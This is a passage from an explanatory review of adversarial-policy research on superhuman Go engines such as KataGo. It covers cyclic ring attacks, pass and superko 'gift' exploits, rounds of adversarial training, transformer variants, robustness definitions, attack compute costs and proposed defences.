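This argument is convincing if the question is whether the errors help an opponent win games. But Lan and colleagues wanted to test whether an engine judges a position correctly, and people regularly give engines positions that the engine didn't create. For example, an amateur who reviews a game with KataGo may well submit a record that contains wasted moves by both sides. The unusual history probably contributes to the failures, but the test that averaged over two move orders suggests that it explains only part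 of them.

Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on a board they designed by hand, where Black can always win by connecting a row of separate groups, answering each threat as it comes. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The team presents such boards as a useful way to find blind spots, but notes that an engine might never allow them to arise.

Lan and colleagues object that the passing attack depends on the computer scoring rules, and that the adversary "still loses to KataGo based on realistic judgments".

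Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to use. It had also trained under these rules more often than under any other set, although they made up only a few percent to 20% of its training data. The team had switched off KataGo's optional settings for passing earlier against humans. The early pass is therefore a real mistake, and so is a value of 99.5%, because the network receives the rules as input. However, the mistake is about when a game can safely end under computer rules, and it doesn't show that KataGo misjudges which groups are alive. A human who saw the board would agree that KataGo was far ahead.

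The cyclic attack avoids both objections. KataGo chooses all its own moves, so the game history is genuine. The adversary wins by capturing a large group, which decides the game under human scoring too. Lan and colleagues' criticism doesn't cover this attack, which Wang and colleagues added in the second version of their paper. The attack shows that an opponent playing legal moves can lead a superhuman engine into a misjudgement that loses the game. It remains unknown whether an opponent could also exploit the errors that Lan and colleagues found, because nobody has shown that the positions containing them can arise when the engine chooses its own moves.

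### Trained opponents in other studies

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained a similar opponent in *Approximate Exploitability* before the work on KataGo appeared. When one player's strategy is fixed, finding the strongest counter-strategy, called a best response, is a single-player learning problem. A learned opponent only approximates the best response, so its win rate is a lower bound on how badly the engine can lose. For the same reason, a failed attack doesn't prove that an engine is robust.

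Timbers and colleagues attacked DeepMind's AlphaZero-style Go engines, which played with 800 visits. As in the KataGo attacks, the opponent's search used the victim's policy head to predict the victim's moves. They tested two versions of the engine. The value head of the first learned from the final result of each game, as in AlphaZero, while that of the second learned from a target based on estimates 25 steps later in the game. The second version won about 77% of the games between the two, but the trained opponent beat it in about 40% of games, compared with about 20% against the first version. The change to value training therefore made the engine both stronger and easier to exploit, though this may not be a general pattern, since only one pair of engines was compared.

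Timbers and colleagues write that their opponent's win rate reached around 90% after a curriculum that raised the victim's visits from 1 to 800 in stages. Wang and colleagues read the paper's graph as showing 90% against an engine without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that the victim's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. On either reading, a trained opponent won most of its games against a searching AlphaZero engine, but the attack on KataGo is stronger evidence because it worked at up to ten million visits. Timbers and colleagues don't analyse how their opponent won, so it is unclear from their results whether it used rings, passes or something else.

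Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, ran a comparable test on Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of it won 90.1% of games. Rubin then attacked an agent that combines a policy and a value head with search. Since the opponent's cards are hidden, its search samples possible hands and decks and averages the value head's estimates over them. The attacker won 61.9% of games when the agent used 16 samples and 69.3% when it used 64.

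The agent with search was harder to exploit, although it still lost most of its games, and more samples didn't make it safer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the agent's network also differs from ByteRL's and Rubin didn't attack that network without search. The searching agent also had the advantage of knowing the attacker's deck list. Both settings used less search than the competition's time limit allows, and Rubin didn't test the full-strength version against an attacker.

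## Can training or a new architecture remove the weaknesses?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack by training the engine on ring-shaped groups. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions based on the attacker's strategy. The share of these games grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged. The results of these games help correct the value head, and the searches help correct the policy head.

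The original attacker won 97% of its games against a KataGo network that had no adversarial training. After adversarial training, KataGo stopped losing to that attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested KataGo's training on rings and two of the researchers' own defences: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of the convolutional network. The researchers used the method of Wang and colleagues to train new attackers against each defended engine. Every engine lost most of its games to at least one of these attackers, even with enough search to be superhuman by the team's estimate.

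### What would count as robust?

Human robustness, one of three definitions Tseng and colleagues use, compares the engine with a person at the moments that decide a game. A hypothetical all-knowing observer can pause the game and hand the next moves to a player of ordinary skill, without revealing what happens later. The engine isn't human-robust if that player would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners capture dead stones they could safely ignore, which would defeat a cyclic attack by accident.

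None of the tested engines meets this standard. In most of the cyclic attacks, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the attacker's small group inside it, which has few liberties.

Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation *C* that produces a winning opponent:

$$R_p=\min\{\,C : \text{the opponent wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

One measure of an engine's robustness is the least compute needed to produce an opponent that wins a fraction *p* of games against it, while using no more compute per move than the engine. At *p* = 0.5, this amount can't exceed the compute used to train the engine, because a second copy of the engine would win half the games. An actual attack gives only an upper limit, since another attack may need less compute.

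Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which extra search raises the engine's win rate against the attacker. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues let each engine play a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the engine needs a larger increase in search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, search corrects its errors poorly. All the defended engines did worse than this baseline against their strongest attackers.

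### A gift of two stones

One new attack on KataGo relies not on rings but on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the cyclic attacker that hadn't yet learned to build rings. It sets up a shape in which KataGo plays a stone that leaves two of its own stones open to capture. After the attacker captures them, KataGo needs to recapture one stone, but superko forbids the move. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo usually loses the game.

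The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although the team estimates that this network is superhuman at 64. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, its network receives the forbidden moves as an input, and the gift wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule. But superko almost never changes the best move in ordinary games, so self-play gives the network little practice with the exceptions, and both the value and policy heads fail to detect the danger.

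More search fixes this error fairly quickly, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. The refutation is only a few moves deep, whereas a cyclic attacker can put many moves between the decisive mistake and the capture. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the original cyclic attack, reproduced the gift attack against the raw network but failed at 256 and 512 visits. With search, the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to see what follows. Pelrine would have had to balance the value of moves all over the board to keep the search in that range.

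### Larger rings

The December 2023 network had trained on rings for a year, but cyclic attacks still worked against it. After further training, a cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker and the gift attacker to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

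Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker against the May 2024 network. This attacker builds a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine needed three attempts to beat the December 2023 network with this strategy at 4,096 visits. The earlier cyclic attack had taken him more than 20 attempts against the same network at 512 visits, because it requires a much more specific arrangement of stones.

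KataGo's training made the engine somewhat more robust. The original attack won 72% of games against the older network even at ten million visits, so a 56% win rate against the newer network at 65,536 visits is an improvement. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the training narrows the range of rings that work. But the engine is still far from robust, because despite its superhuman strength it loses more than half its games to a strategy amateurs can defend against.

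### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on someone finding each new kind of ring and adding it to the training positions. Tseng and colleagues automated this process. They began with the KataGo network and the cyclic attacker from the original study. In each of nine rounds, they trained the engine against the attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved engine. The engine played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

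In every round, the engine quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against that round's attacker, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, and it remained vulnerable with very little search. The ninth attacker, trained against the final engine, won 59% of games when the engine used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536.

The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done poorly at 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker beat the engines from those rounds even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier attackers did poorly because they had got stuck during training, not because the engine had become robust.

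All nine attackers capture rings, varying the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the others, but the engine has to learn many of them separately.

To test the final engine against an attack from outside the nine rounds, the team trained a new attacker from the early version that didn't yet build rings. It also learned a cyclic attack, but with an unusual ring that includes bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. Normally an opponent can't cut a bamboo joint, because the owner can answer a move on one of the two points in the gap by playing on the other. The attacker surrounds the ring while leaving many of its own stones open to capture, and then threatens to cut a joint. The engine makes the usual connecting move and loses the whole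 ring on the next turn. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones.

This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another new attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attacker and passes on its first few moves, won 91% at the lower visit count and 5% at the higher one. Search therefore protects the engine much better against these two attacks than it protected the original KataGo network.

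However, the low win rates at 4,096 visits don't prove that the engine is safe there. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. With more training, these attackers might also find one. The ninth attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so a successful strategy exists even at that depth of search.

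The defence also weakened the engine somewhat in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final engine lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from, a deficit of about 107 Elo points.

The ninth attacker also beat the December 2023 KataGo network, which it had never trained against, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The cyclic attacker trained against that KataGo network won only 5% of games against the final engine. The nine rounds seem to have given broader protection than KataGo's hand-written positions, although this comparison uses only one attacker against each engine.

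### A transformer without convolutions

If the weakness arises because each convolution covers only a small area of the board, a transformer should avoid it, because each of its layers can combine information from the whole board.

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs and output heads but replaced the trunk with a 16-layer vision transformer, a kind of transformer developed for images. The transformer divides the board into 2-by-2 patches. They trained it only on its own self-play games, so it couldn't learn the mistake from games played by convolutional engines. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

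After further training against the transformer engine, the cyclic attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The two architectures seem to share the weakness, because the attacker trained against the transformer also won many games against a small convolutional network the team trained for comparison.

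The error also appears in the value after search. On an 11-by-11 board, the team built a position with a ring that Black can win. At 512 visits, the engine gave White an average win rate of 79.9%. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the engine evaluated the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%.

The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to follow a large ring. Its failure on an 11-by-11 board, where rings are small, makes this explanation less likely, but Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also found signs of a small advantage for transformers. During training, the small convolutional network became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower playing strength than the transformer did.

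### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues express the cost of each attack as a share of the computation used to train the engine it beats. They include the cost of the older attacker from which training began. The last column, calculated from their figures, counts only the additional training:

| Engine | Attack | Full cost | Additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 13% | 4% |
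| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 13% | 3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | large ring | 9% | 0.7% |
| After nine rounds | ninth attacker | 26% | 4% |
| After nine rounds | bamboo joints | 5% | 4% |
| After nine rounds | passes first | 9% | 0.7% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 467% | 73% |

The total compute used to develop an attacker is the right measure for someone starting from nothing. Anyone who already has a cyclic attacker needs only the compute for additional training, which for the large-ring attack on KataGo was less than 1% of the compute used to train the engine. For the ninth attacker, the total is also hard to interpret because it includes the compute for the eight earlier attackers. Those attackers were also needed to train the engine, so their compute counts towards both the attack and the defence.

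The cyclic attacker took 467% as much compute in total as training the transformer did, so the result doesn't show that the engine can be beaten with little compute. Training a second transformer from scratch would take 100% and win half the games. The attacker's percentage is so high mainly because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with an estimated 41,511 for KataGo's May 2024 network. The attack still shows that the engine isn't human-robust.

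Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days of training, while training the engine to stop them took only 282. This favours a defender who knows which attack is coming, but a defender preparing for unknown attacks also needs the compute to find them.

### Why does the weakness survive?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why strong engines keep misjudging rings, including Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks count a ring's liberties more than once. The transformer result weakens Wu's explanation considerably, because it shows that an engine can have the weakness without convolutions. Tseng and colleagues say the result disproves the idea that convolutions cause the weakness, but the choice of network may still affect how severe it is.

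*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compares two 10-block networks trained on the same million games by strong human players. One was fully convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional blocks with three transformer blocks. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

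The mixed network also predicted the owners of the ring's points more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. The true owner is recorded as −1 or 1, so predicting 0 everywhere, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1. The mixed network did about that well on average, while the convolutional network was usually confident and wrong. This is a clear improvement, but the attacker had trained against KataGo, and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. KataGo's own defence also looked successful until someone retrained the attacker.

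Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. An engine that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit a doomed ring. The transformer result doesn't rule this out, because that engine also learned from self-play. Possible remedies include training against a varied population of opponents and methods that have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego, but the team didn't test any of these.

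The convolutional network in the mixed-design study learned from human games and still misjudged rings badly, which is evidence that self-play isn't the whole explanation. The network was much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may reflect generally poor play, but that wouldn't explain such confident errors about who owned the ring. Large rings in danger are rare in human games, as they are in self-play games.

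Wu puts much of the blame on this rarity in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He describes a common rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The opponent can eventually force the owner of a false eye to fill it. The rule can fail when a group forms a loop, as in the two-headed dragon, where a group lives with two eyes that look false. People can usually learn this exception after a short explanation, but a network that rarely sees it keeps applying the ordinary rule.

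A comment on the forum post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives another reason why errors in counting liberties may be especially hard to correct. A group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it, so the network learns a consistent rule from its training data. But the value of liberties depends on the surrounding groups. A group with 15 liberties may still die if the opposing groups around it have two eyes and it has none. Ordinary games therefore don't determine how a network should treat an impossibly high count, and different networks may treat it differently.

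If rarity is the problem, more varied attacks in training should help. The nine rounds support this in part, because each engine handled all the attacks it had trained against, and attackers from outside the process did poorly at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect an engine fully, and that more efficient ways of finding attacks would make this practical. Wu is more doubtful, because fights between groups can combine different liberties, eyes and numbers of groups in so many ways that some may always remain untested.

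The evidence fits the view that the networks rarely see certain positions in training and learn rules too narrow to cover them, and that architecture affects how often they fail. No experiment has yet varied the training method and the architecture separately in engines of KataGo's strength.

### Defences proposed in 2025 and 2026

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) changed the search instead of the network. They trained an agent to cross an 8-by-8 maze and then moved the gaps in its walls, which made the network's policy and value outputs partly wrong. Their search follows the highest estimated value without an exploration bonus, keeps part of the search tree from one move to the next, and blocks paths that return to an earlier state. Each change helped a little, but together they made the agent nearly optimal with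 a small search.

The mazes contain no opponent, so this doesn't test the method against an attacker. It also isn't clear that the method would help in Go. In the maze, future rewards count for less the longer they take to reach, so an agent that keeps running into a new wall gradually lowers its estimate for that route. Go engines don't discount values like this, and a doomed ring can look safe until just before its capture. A deeper search might reach that capture sooner. But without an exploration bonus, the search might never try a good move whose initial value is too low. Blocking loops would add little, because Go already forbids repeated positions.

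*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard et al., 2026) proposes a transformer with an additional "belief" head, which estimates how stable a position is and how reliable the network's outputs are. When the estimated risk is high, a gate suppresses moves that the policy head rates highly. This is meant to catch confident blunders without a large tree search.

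Yaghoubi and colleagues report 30% fewer blunders in the endgame but give no supporting data, and they didn't test the engine against an attacker. The belief head may also share the errors it is supposed to catch. It takes its input from the same transformer as the policy head, and some of its training data comes from KataGo and could pass on KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

Neither proposal has been tested against a new attack aimed at the improved engine, and neither has VISA-VIS. Lan and colleagues did test history averaging this way.

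### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed since Tseng and colleagues' last attack. A larger convolutional network came out in May 2024, but they didn't attack it because their software would have needed substantial changes. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the first official release with transformer support came out on July 29, 2026, and the new models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. By September, a transformer had the highest reliable rating in the main training run, although the developers reported that training problems were probably keeping the transformers below full strength.

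These updates don't mention cyclic attacks, and nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a trained attacker. Switching to transformers may help with rings, as it did in the mixed-design study, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that the switch doesn't reliably remove the weakness.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some unusual combination of a large ring and its surroundings can still mislead the network. Judging known positions correctly is also weak evidence that a network can withstand a new attacker. KataGo's May 2024 network had learned to beat the previous cyclic attacker in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, but a new attacker beat it in 75% of games after 293 GPU-days of additional training.
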